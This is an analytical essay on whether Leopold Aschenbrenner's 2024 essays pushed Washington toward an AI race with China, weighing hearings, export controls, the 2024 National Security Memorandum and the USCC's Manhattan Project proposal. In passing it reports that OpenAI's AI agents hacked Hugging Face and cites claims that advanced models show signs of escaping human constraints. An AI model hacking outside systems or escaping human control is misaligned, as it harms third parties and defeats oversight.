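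The senators in 2025 also framed the discussion as a race. They called their hearing "Winning the AI Race", and Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana asked each witness for five words or fewer on what the government should do to win it. Lisa Su, who runs the chip company AMD, asked for "policies to help us run faster in the innovation race". Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, wanted more electricians. Sheehy's wording made it harder for witnesses to answer without accepting that there was a race. Wildeford's main guess was that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood, which had changed a great deal in two years.

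Altman explained to the Senate that he still thought some policy was good, but that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". He may have been sincere, but Chinese competition had also become harder to ignore. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, to widespread alarm in America, and Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. Executives therefore had reason to talk about China more in 2025 than in 2023, even if they had never heard of Aschenbrenner.

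The essays therefore explain little of the change in the companies' language. They could have given Altman or his speechwriters an argument, and OpenAI's staff certainly knew Aschenbrenner. But the companies adopted the new language as they faced a new administration and a strong Chinese competitor, and they could have got everything in it from other sources.

In 2026 some of the industry's language changed again. One weekend in early September, OpenAI published several blog posts expressing worry, including "An Alien Mind" by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Michael Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, considered it the year's most candid statement from a leading lab about what its builders think they are making. Casey Newton (2026) reported in *The AI safety vibe shift* that days later Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation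 from Anthropic in a post that drew 159 million views. In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, researchers told Huo Jingnan (2026) that the companies were too focused on racing while safety fell behind. OpenAI's AI agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Aschenbrenner's 165 pages of essays warned about both losing to China and losing control of AI, so they cannot explain why OpenAI stressed competition with China in 2025 and the danger of AI in September 2026. The election and the hacking incident might explain the change. Commercial motives explain little more than the essays do, because critics can find one for almost anything an AI company says. Newton thought the public should take the 2026 warnings seriously, but he acknowledged that people could reasonably dismiss even these as marketing or as an attempt to shape regulation in the companies'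 favour.

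## Three views of what the essays changed in Washington

Most people who have written about the essays accept that officials, or at least their advisers, read them. They disagree about whether the essays helped start a race, put existing beliefs into words, or gave Washington little more than slogans.

### The essays pushed the United States towards a race

*Against Aschenbrenner*, published in July 2024, six weeks after the essays, accused Aschenbrenner of helping to create the dangerous world he claimed only to describe. The argument starts from securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book. According to the theory, an issue becomes a matter of security only when somebody with enough authority declares it a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a nation, and the people who need convincing agree. They will then accept measures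 they would normally reject, such as war, mass surveillance or lockdowns.

The author imagines a country that builds a coal power station beside its border, where the pollution kills ten of its neighbour's citizens every year. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the power station. If the same country fired a missile across the border and killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a serious option. Governments treat missiles as attacks and pollution as a nuisance, even when the pollution kills more people.

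The next step draws on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied ten attempts to persuade the great powers that something threatened all of humanity. His cases included the spread of nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. Sears concluded that such attempts failed when governments worried more about their own nation's survival than about everyone's. A government that fears a rival more than a threat to humanity has reason to arm rather than accept shared limits. In the 1940s, plans to put atomic energy under international control failed because governments feared falling behind in an arms race. The efforts on the ozone hole and biological weapons went better.

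The author counted words to show that Aschenbrenner had put the nation first. "National security" appears 31 times in the essays and "humanity" six times. Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity, while three refer to an "existential race" with China. These counts are crude, since Aschenbrenner also wrote at length about controlling superintelligence. But he did say that the scenario that worried him most was an adversary such as China stealing an automated AI researcher.

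The author thought that officials who saw AGI this way would be unable to use an American lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner wanted them to. Aschenbrenner's plan needs officials who are frightened enough to build the Project to calm down enough to suspend it within a few years. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed, and during the Cold War American officials believed in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist.

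The argument also holds that if AGI costs much more than Aschenbrenner estimated, perhaps only a government would pay for it, and only if it thought the nation's survival was at stake. His forecast would then come true partly because people believed it. If nobody had frightened governments into spending, AGI would take longer to arrive, and a worldwide halt would be cheap, because states would only be giving up an expense they had never wanted. This reasoning was sound in July 2024, but it depended on private investors being unwilling to pay. They have since put up far more than the author seems to have expected, as in the $500 billion Stargate plan.

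Finally, *Against Aschenbrenner* warned of war. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence might let one country disable another's nuclear weapons. A nuclear power that saw this coming would have a strong reason to attack first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) developed the point that December, arguing that the assumptions behind a race also make it extremely dangerous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. The race could start a war between great powers, lead to a loss of control over the AI, or undermine democracy at home. *Against Aschenbrenner* also found some hope in these assumptions. Since neither side has superintelligence or can be sure of winning, both might prefer not to build it. By contrast, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946 partly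 because the Americans already had the bomb.

This explains how the essays could cause a race if the right people believed them, but in 2024 there was little evidence that they did. The author noted that *The Economist* had run an article about "situational awareness" without naming Aschenbrenner, and thought Aschenbrenner's effect would depend mostly on how AI safety researchers responded. One reader commented that the essays had convinced them "pretty hardcore" that a national-security approach was most likely to succeed, and that the critique had left them "a little chastened". This is a rare recorded case of the essays changing someone's mind, but the reader was a forum commenter, and their new opinion had begun to weaken within six weeks.

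Aaronson came to a similar worry in a different way. In 2024 he had expected a national-security reader to see the essays as a call to action. By October 2025, he told Goldman, he worried about who that reader might be. The message that America must speed up AI at all costs to beat China had reached Washington just as people who already wanted to accelerate AI were gaining power, including the investor Marc Andreessen and the Trump advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios. Aaronson thought such people would use the essays even if Aschenbrenner did not share their view. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's passages about caution and pausing would make no difference, because the people using his work could leave them out. But Aaronson was describing a risk, and he gave no example of an accelerationist relying on the essays.

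Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied talk of an AI race since at least 2018, makes a broader charge in a book chapter called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He considers it plausible that AI will one day let the leading country hold its advantage indefinitely (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). But he objects to the claim that China is already racing for that advantage.

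Much of the evidence for this is in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, whose author was writing a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, aims to put AI to use across industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to gather the country's compute in one place, which a state AGI project would need. Some Chinese executives want AGI, but they have had much less to spend than their American rivals. Zhipu, a leading Chinese lab, had raised a total of about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

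Ó hÉigeartaigh's account supports the case against talk of a race in general more than the case against Aschenbrenner. Transformer's history begins in 2017 and gives the essays one paragraph, amid its coverage of defence contractors, think tanks, chief executives and lobbying groups. If so many Americans were describing a race, little might have changed without Aschenbrenner.

### Whether the rivalry needed the talk

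In a reply to *Against Aschenbrenner*, Stephen Clare said it treated the choice between racing and cooperating as a choice of narrative and ignored incentives. Clare thought the critique had to show that Aschenbrenner was wrong to expect a treaty to collapse, and that racing was more dangerous than trying to cooperate when the attempt might fail. Another commenter, Charlie Harrison, suggested that military and economic incentives could matter as much as rhetoric.

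The author admitted missing Aschenbrenner's paragraph on treaties, but replied that the attitude itself partly caused the instability. States that care most about survival, the author argued, might reach a stable agreement unless someone convinces them that the other side is certain to cheat. Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner had been far too dismissive of cooperation. By the end, they disagreed mainly about how governments behave when they are afraid.

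Statements from China bear on this, because if China would have raced anyway, the race did not depend on the essays. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology" and that officials had to master high-end chips and basic software. In the same session Xi warned of unprecedented risks. In September 2026 the Chinese commentator Zhou Li wrote in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026) that every major country saw AI as a way to seize the commanding heights of future development. He was pleased that Chinese labs were closing the gap, and noted that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, had come fourth among 189 models in an independent ranking. He described a competition mostly over prices, open models and electricity, not a dash for superintelligence.

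Two months later *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the name Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). The essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could form goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. It also says that AI is reshaping the international balance of power, and accuses "certain countries" of treating everything about AI as a security issue, repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. As a result, it says, the major powers trust each other less and can hardly work together on military AI or joint risk assessment.

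The *Qiushi* complaint resembles the securitisation argument, though a party journal has obvious reasons to blame American policy. Those who agree with Aschenbrenner can cite it as evidence that China links AI to national power, while Ó hÉigeartaigh's allies can point out that an authoritative Chinese journal now describes superintelligence as a danger to everyone, the attitude Sears thought made cooperation possible. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) cautions that some readers take the *Qiushi* piece as the journal's own opinion and not a change in policy, and that it does not call for slowing down.

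Other Chinese signals are mixed. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that as recently as September 2026, Beijing dismissed Silicon Valley's warnings of human extinction as "fearmongering" and worried instead about people using AI to tear society apart. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

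Most of this evidence consists of statements from 2025 and 2026, when Americans had already been talking about a race for years, so it cannot show whether China would have competed as hard if they had talked differently. China's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 is more useful because it predates the essays by seven years. It shows that China wanted to lead without American prompting, but it contains little about superintelligence. Alvin Graylin takes roughly this position in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He accepts that the competition is real but thinks the story of a decisive race with a permanent winner is incomplete.

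Rendall and colleagues think the prophecy of a race could still fulfil itself, because China is not obviously racing now but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. Transformer describes a small example. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the Trump administration's new AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. The participant was talking about the plan, though, not about Aschenbrenner.

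People who blame the essays for a race must therefore show that officials changed their minds after reading them, that the United States then acted differently, and that China responded by competing harder for AGI. The Shanghai story supports only the last claim, and only weakly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) wrote in *Against racing to AGI* that the essays had "reportedly been influential in US policy circles", but "reportedly" suggests that they were repeating others.

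### The essays put existing beliefs into words

The view that the essays succeeded because their readers were ready for them is most common among people who knew Aschenbrenner or worked near him. One of them, a governance expert, said he had packaged the labs' "common wisdom". A current OpenAI employee told Goldman that his skill was "knowing where the puck is skating". A former OpenAI researcher said that Aschenbrenner understood the zeitgeist and had attracted powerful people with a story that suited their mood: America needed to beat China and take AI security more seriously. Former colleagues may want to play down the success of someone who left and became rich, but his friend Douglas also thought the essays expressed what researchers already felt.

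The race framing that Aschenbrenner popularised and the main objection to it were both at least five years old when he published in 2024. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, said that an AI race had "long since established itself" in practice and in less public discussion. It cited a 2018 paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, which warned that the race framing was itself dangerous.

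*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, found what it calls "AI nationalism". Speakers tied AI to sources of American pride, namely innovation, business, democracy and an open society, which made the technology harder to criticise. Industry witnesses described AI as inevitable but so fragile that anything beyond light regulation might stop its progress. Officials who heard these arguments in 2023 had already met the idea that America should lead in AI before Aschenbrenner's essays appeared in 2024.

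The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the framing to specialists who saw chips as the best way to control AI, and to Biden officials who applied the idea to China. Like Aschenbrenner's critics, it calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. But it says this process was already under way by October 2022, before Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI.

The evidence from Amadori and colleagues is less helpful than it looks. They sort experts' opinions about AI into three doctrines and use the essays as a main source for one of them, the "dominance doctrine". Its believers expect AI to automate AI research, giving the leader an advantage that nobody can close and that will become overwhelming military power. The paper quotes similar claims from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the defence research institute RAND and others, so Aschenbrenner was clearly not alone by 2025.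 But several of these texts came out after his essays appeared in June 2024, and their writers could have read him.

Even *Against Aschenbrenner* partly supports this account. It concedes that governments had already come to see AI as a source of national supremacy, so it was probably easier to frighten them about China than about human extinction. It also reports an anonymous scholar's remark that Aschenbrenner could have had a large impact or a positive one, and chose the large one. If the large impact was possible because officials already leaned that way, he influenced them less than his critics fear.

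To prove their point, people who credit packaging and timing need evidence about what officials believed. What OpenAI's researchers believed in early 2024 doesn't matter if nobody in the Pentagon agreed with them. They also have to separate the belief that the US should beat China at AI from the belief that machines might replace AI researchers by 2027. An official could have held the first in 2023 while thinking of drones, chips and exports, and never have considered the second. If so, the essays could have supplied the deadline to officials who already saw AI as a race.

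The essays' presentation may also have mattered to officials who already agreed with Aschenbrenner. An official who had kept quiet about AGI for fear of sounding foolish could now send a superior a much-discussed text by a former OpenAI researcher.

### Washington took the slogans and left the programme

In this account, the essays, or others like them, affected how politicians spoke. Politicians said the United States would win the AI race, build quickly and stay ahead of China. But they did not take up Aschenbrenner's calls for locked-down labs, government control and time spent on safety.

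*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 scorecard of his forecasts, found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had held up. His political forecasts were less accurate. He had expected Washington to treat AGI as a security emergency, but it made commercial deals and relaxed its export controls instead. The scorecard attributes the difference to political coalitions being harder to predict than trends in computing and energy.

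Legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson point to a similar mismatch in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). They recall that one of President Trump's first acts in office was to cancel Biden's requirement that AI companies report basic safety information. The Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", followed six months later. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) adds that national-security experts were angry with the administration for letting Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chips to China. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a few months could be decisive, so a government that believed his essays would hardly have allowed the sales.

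Rendall and colleagues think this undermines Aschenbrenner's whole plan. He assumed that a country far enough ahead would want to use its lead for safety. The Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI but, in their judgement, has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. They also see the later decision to let Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips into China, under certain conditions, as a sign that America is not racing consistently either.

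A simple explanation for the chip sales is that Trump's advisers mean something different by "race" than Aschenbrenner does. Transformer quotes Sacks saying that America wins when "the world runs on the American technology stack". Selling chips abroad helps America win that race, but would make it harder to win the one Aschenbrenner describes. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Krishnan rejected the forecast the essays depend on, so he cannot have taken his policy from them. This also complicates Aaronson's worry, because although accelerationists could adopt Aschenbrenner's urgency about China, some of them rejected his reason for it.

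A study of official language offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) mapped policy documents from 2023 to 2025 by linking terms that appeared within about 15 words of each other. In the American texts, "risk" had the most links, and the terms most closely tied to "safety" were "robustness" and "reliability", which are words for managing a product's faults rather than fighting for national survival. Guo and Zhang conclude that governments can describe AI in the same alarmed terms and still turn those terms into very different routines. But the American documents include Biden's executive order of October 2023, which predates the essays, so the study cannot show what changed after them.

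Critics who blame the essays for a race can reply by citing securitisation theory, which holds that a frightened public will accept extraordinary measures. Dropping safety rules in the name of beating China could be one of them. But *Against Aschenbrenner* predicted more specifically that the national-security establishment would take over AGI policy and make it in secret. Selling advanced chips to China does not fit that prediction.

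This account implies that Washington got its slogans from Aschenbrenner, but "winning the race" is too common a phrase to trace. If politicians got it from lobbyists or from each other, they did not take it from the essays. It may also be too early to say that Washington did not adopt his programme, because Aschenbrenner expected the Project in 2027 or 2028, after a shock to officials. By September 2026, according to 周, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was encouraging leading AI companies to discuss placing about 5 per cent of their shares in a vehicle chosen by the government. This would fall far short of merging the labs, but it would still be a substantial intervention.

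### What would decide between them

Four questions separate the three accounts.

| Question | The essays pushed policy if... | They voiced existing beliefs if... | Washington took only the slogans if... |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did officials believe before June 2024? | few expected AGI soon or saw it as a contest with China | many already believed both | many wanted to beat China, and few took AGI seriously before or after |
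| Can anyone trace specific proposals to the essays? | yes, including unusual ones such as the Project | no, or the proposals have older sources | phrases have a trail back to the essays, but proposals do not |
| Does later policy match the essays? | yes, including secrecy and state control | yes, but mainly where the essays repeated older ideas | only on speed, construction and winning |
| Would spending on AI have risen anyway? | no, or much later | yes, at about the same pace | either answer fits |

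Officials' earlier beliefs matter most and are the hardest to establish. Without knowing them, we can't tell whether anyone's beliefs changed. Public statements are a poor guide, since an official who expected AGI in 2027 had good reasons not to say so in 2023. Memories collected later are not much better, because people tend to remember having expected what happened. Memos, staff appointments and budget requests from before June 2024 would be more reliable.

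In November 2024, a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. This is the proposal that looks most like it was borrowed from the essays, but the comparison was reportedly in use years earlier. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. A commissioner could have got the idea from Aschenbrenner, from Altman or from reading about the original project, so the proposal's details would be better evidence of the essays' influence than its name.

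Aschenbrenner also forecast much of what he recommended, so a match between the essays and later policy is weak evidence that they influenced it. A mismatch is more informative, because officials who relax chip controls and leave the labs' security to the companies are not following his advice, even if they have read the essays.

The claim that the essays made their own forecast come true depends mostly on when companies decided to spend. If they had already committed to enormous data centres by the spring of 2024, AGI was going to arrive on roughly the same schedule with or without the essays. If they raised their plans only after governments and investors took up Aschenbrenner's argument, his critics have a much better case.

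## Whether the race framing came from the essays

Officials in Washington were describing AI as a race with China at least three years before Aschenbrenner published his essays. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade. Aschenbrenner may still have changed what officials thought the race was about.

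The idea of a race to build machines smarter than people is older still. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (August 2025) cites the author Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. Vinge thought work would continue even if every government was terrified of the result, because a country that banned it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. Aschenbrenner's reasoning in 2024 was similar. It is harder to establish when people in government began to think this way.

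### Official thinking before June 2024

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, shaped much of the policy. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes a "Sullivan doctrine" of staying several generations ahead of China in advanced technology, especially semiconductors and AI. His method, called "small yard, high fence", was to strongly protect the few technologies that mattered most to American security.

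In October 2022 the administration restricted exports to China of the chips used to train advanced AI models. The Commerce Department justified the controls by pointing to China's use of such chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance. In The Verge's January 2026 interview, *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, Sullivan recalls that Nvidia objected that it would lose a lot of money. The administration went ahead anyway. Officials who impose what looks like a heavy cost on a leading American company probably mean what they say about staying ahead, so the controls are better evidence of their beliefs than a speech would be. But the controls don't show that anyone expected AGI.

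A White House exercise from 2022 is better evidence on that point. Sullivan told TIME that he began a scenario-planning process that year to prepare for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce met in the Situation Room with colleagues from the science policy and national intelligence offices. They tried to anticipate what the United States and China would each do, "playing them against each other to see how the race might unfold". According to The Verge, they considered possibilities ranging from trade wars to real wars. Their scenarios assumed that American export controls would stay in place, which Sullivan later conceded may have been a failure of imagination.

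If Sullivan's account is accurate, senior officials were discussing a race to AGI about two years before the essays came out. At the time of those discussions, Aschenbrenner had not yet joined OpenAI and apparently still thought AGI was far off.

There is reason to be cautious about Sullivan's account because the details are classified and he described the exercise to reporters about three years later, when AGI had become an ordinary topic of conversation in Washington. The two outlets that interviewed him also differ in emphasis. TIME presents AGI as the reason for the exercise, whereas The Verge mentions it last, as something that might "possibly even" happen. Still, Sullivan named six departments and offices that took part, so many people could contradict him if he had invented it.

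Planning for AGI also doesn't imply expecting it, since governments plan for many wars they think they will never fight. The exercise was secret, so a Senate aide or a colonel who was not in the room would have learned nothing from it. The essays could have been the first serious argument for imminent AGI that such people read, even if the national security adviser had already heard the same arguments.

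### The National Security Memorandum

On 24 October 2024, some 20 weeks after the essays appeared, Biden signed the first National Security Memorandum on AI. It set out how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should use the technology and protect America's lead in it. Biden had ordered the memorandum before the essays appeared, in section 4.8 of his executive order of 30 October 2023.

In *Aram Gavoor on the Biden Administration's AI National Security Memo*, a Lawfare podcast, Frazier, Gavoor and Patja (2024) explain that the order gave officials 270 days to send the White House a draft. The draft was therefore due on 26 July 2024, about seven weeks after Aschenbrenner published the essays. Because the order came before the essays, they cannot explain why the memorandum exists, but its drafters had time to read them and revise the text before Biden signed it.

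Parts of Sullivan's speech launching the memorandum do resemble the essays. He said at the National Defense University that some experts expected AI's capabilities to keep growing exponentially and to build on themselves, perhaps well within the decade. He wanted the government to be ready for wherever AI was heading in "2025, 2027, 2030, and beyond". He said the country risked falling behind unless it added tens or even hundreds of gigawatts to the grid within a few years. The memorandum also made foreign threats to the American AI industry a top-tier intelligence priority and directed agencies to help AI developers defend themselves against spies.

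Sullivan could have got all of this without the essays. He said he had spent four years meeting the heads of AI labs, cloud-computing companies, researchers and engineers. If Aschenbrenner's forecasts were already common wisdom in the labs, Sullivan could have heard them from the chief executives. He also previewed new rules on exporting AI chips, which he said came out of a year of discussions in the Situation Room and with allies and industry. Most of that year came before the essays.

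Sullivan also departed from the essays on their central claim. He gave about as much time to experts who thought AI had reached a plateau, or soon would, as to those who expected explosive progress, and said his job was to prepare for the whole range. He never mentioned AGI or superintelligence in his prepared remarks. He thought it was in many ways good that private companies led the field, partly because taxpayers did not have to pay the full cost of training the models, whereas Aschenbrenner expected Congress to spend trillions.

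Sullivan worried most that America would have the best models and still lose because its rivals put theirs to military use sooner, while Aschenbrenner worried about who would build the most powerful system first. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of months could be decisive, which would make it much less important how quickly the military adopted current models. Sullivan's emphasis on adoption suggests that he was still thinking about a long competition, even though he allowed that a short lead might be decisive.

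Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University who attended the speech, thought the important change was a faster way for the government to buy AI, though he expected few people to notice it. The government had funded much of the early work on nuclear physics, rocketry and stealth aircraft, but private companies had taken the lead in AI, so the security agencies had to learn to buy AI products before they went out of date. Gavoor told Frazier and colleagues that the White House had been more hesitant about generative AI in its rules for civilian agencies that spring. The memorandum, by contrast, pushed the security agencies towards the most advanced models.

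The new priority on espionage is the part closest to Aschenbrenner's programme. He had called for the labs to lock down, and the government was at least offering them help. But a drafter would not have needed the essays to think of protecting AI companies from spies. Gladstone AI had raised the same problem three months before the essays, and the United States had worried about Chinese theft of its technology for many years before that.

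Sullivan's language soon became more dramatic. In January 2025, with three days left in the job, he phoned reporters with what Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) called a chilling warning that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed in the arms race. This sounds more like Aschenbrenner than the October speech did. Sullivan may have recently changed his mind, but given the 2022 exercise, it seems at least as likely that he was about to leave and felt free to talk about a danger he had been planning for in private. TIME reports that he became increasingly worried about AI in office, but not why.

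### The commission's "Manhattan Project-like program"

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) went much further than Sullivan. Congress created this advisory body in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, released on 19 November 2024, asks Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners listed this first among the ten recommendations, out of 32, that they considered most important. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, approved the report.

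They suggested that Congress authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also suggested that the defence secretary give a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority rating, to the products that AI developers need. Suppliers must fill orders with this rating before any others.

The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet the first standard but not the second, so Congress would have had trouble telling when the programme had succeeded. The definition does not seem to come from Aschenbrenner, whose test for AGI was whether a system could do an AI researcher's job.

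The recommendation appears in the USCC's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), which has plenty of evidence that China wanted to lead in AI. The chapter cites an estimate that state-led investment in semiconductors had passed $150 billion since 2014. The Chinese government aimed to increase the country's computing power by half between 2023 and 2025 and was building data centres in western provinces where land and electricity were cheap. Of almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded over eight months in 2020, 119 appeared to be directly related to AI, and the largest group of these was for autonomous vehicles.

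None of this shows that China was racing to build AGI. After the recommendation, the term "AGI" does not appear again in the chapter's discussion of chips, computing power, models, data and researchers. The main recent policy it describes is China's industrial programme, the AI+ initiative.

Much of the USCC chapter suggests that China was struggling to keep up:

- Chinese firms were about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, according to an American think tank.
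- Alibaba's chairman said Chinese AI companies were at least two years behind American ones.
- Baidu's chief executive complained that China had too many language models and that they wasted computing power.
- Regulators required developers to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers were "safe", and to submit thousands more that it would refuse to answer.

A government could do all this while trying to reach AGI first, but someone who read the chapter without the recommendation would have little reason to think that was the government's aim.

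Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, defended the recommendation. He was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces and would probably gain from more government spending on AI. "China is racing towards AGI," he told Reuters (Martina and Tong, 2024, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*). He argued that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. That is a reason for America to want to be first, but it isn't evidence of what China was trying to do.

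A journalist who criticised the report the day it came out made this the main objection, and compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the 1950s. The journalist also found signs that the authors knew little about AI. The chapter refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". One reader replied that a person can get such details wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously, and that China's published plans were a poor guide to what its leaders privately intended. The journalist answered that if a commission devoted to studying China could offer no evidence of a race to AGI, that was itself a reason to doubt there was one.

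I find that answer persuasive for the published report, but the USCC also received classified briefings and could put material from them in a secret annex.

 

### Where the proposal came from

Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, gave the most direct account of the proposal's origin. In an interview the following February, published in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he said he had "put this idea on the table". He told his colleagues to assume that China's progress might surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them if China was further ahead than they thought.

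Kuiken's argument requires only that China might be racing and that America could find out too late, whereas Helberg's requires that China is racing. This makes Kuiken's argument easier to defend but hard to test, since a lack of evidence won't reassure someone who expects to be surprised. It also suggests that secret intelligence about a Chinese AGI project was not his main reason for the proposal.

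He told Axios that he chose AGI because it "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". By "everyone" he may have meant the AI companies, which had been saying so for years, or people in Washington who had read the essays. He did not mention Aschenbrenner in the published interview, but Axios had edited and condensed it, so the omission means little.

The essays came out early enough to have influenced Kuiken. The USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), the transcript of a technology hearing on 1 February 2024, does not list him as a commissioner, but the November report does. He probably joined between the two. The report was current to 11 October, so the commissioners had four months to read the essays and act on them.

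Kuiken, or whoever gave him the idea for the proposal, probably didn't get it from the hearing. The nine witnesses included a trade lawyer, a cybersecurity executive and several think-tank researchers, and none worked for a leading AI lab. They discussed Chinese technology in American networks, military uses of AI and quantum computing, and commercial progress in fields such as biotechnology. The commission's other five hearings that year are also unlikely sources, since they covered subjects such as consumer products, the Middle East and Chinese stockpiling.

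At the hearing, four months before the essays came out, Helberg told the USCC that China has four times America's population, so if its people became equally productive, its economy could be four times as large and perhaps its military too. "So parity means the West is losing," he said. He called AI "a factory for intelligence" and said that technology dominance "should be our north star". His argument applies to any technology that makes workers more productive, whereas Aschenbrenner's case for a race depends on AI that improves itself. Helberg already wanted America to dominate in technology before the essays appeared, and needed only a reason to make AGI the goal.

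A year after the hearing, Kuiken called the AGI programme a "strategic North Star project", wording similar to Helberg's. The similarity doesn't prove that Helberg was the source, because politicians and executives often call things their north star. The Manhattan Project comparison is just as common, so shared use of it doesn't prove influence either.

As soon as the report came out, some members of the effective altruism movement, to which Aschenbrenner had once belonged, assumed he was partly responsible. One wrote that many important people had read the essays and that Aschenbrenner had promoted them hard. Another thought the essays had probably been influential. Neither named a commissioner who had read them, and the first admitted that the groundwork predated Aschenbrenner's involvement. A third person blamed the movement's support for export controls, arguing that the controls were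 a declaration of hostility and enough to start an arms race even without the essays.

The details of the proposal match the essays less closely than its name does.

| | The essays | Sullivan's speech, October 2024 | The USCC's AGI recommendation, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Superintelligence before China | A lasting lead in AI, whether progress is fast or slow | AGI before China |
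| Who builds it | The leading labs, merged under a government programme | Private companies, with the government as a customer | Private companies on long government contracts |
| Protecting the labs | Security clearances, isolated data centres and a secure site | Intelligence agencies warn companies about threats | Not mentioned |
| Electricity | Natural gas and broad deregulation | Clean power | Not mentioned |
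| Safety | Use part of the lead to solve the control problem | Test advanced models before release | Not mentioned |
| Other countries | An alliance of democracies, then an offer to China | Partnerships abroad and talks with China | Not mentioned |

The commission's proposal most resembles the milder version of the Project, in which the labs would work as defence contractors. Kuiken told Axios that the Apollo program and the original Manhattan Project had also been contracts with industry. He could have taken this model from Aschenbrenner, but the Pentagon buys most of its weapons this way, so it would have been the obvious choice for anyone in Washington.

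The commission's omissions are more telling. It left out the essays' demand for locked-down labs, which it would probably have included if it had taken its plan from them, particularly as its job was to study threats from China. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one, which didn't address whether anyone could control it.

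### What this means for the three accounts

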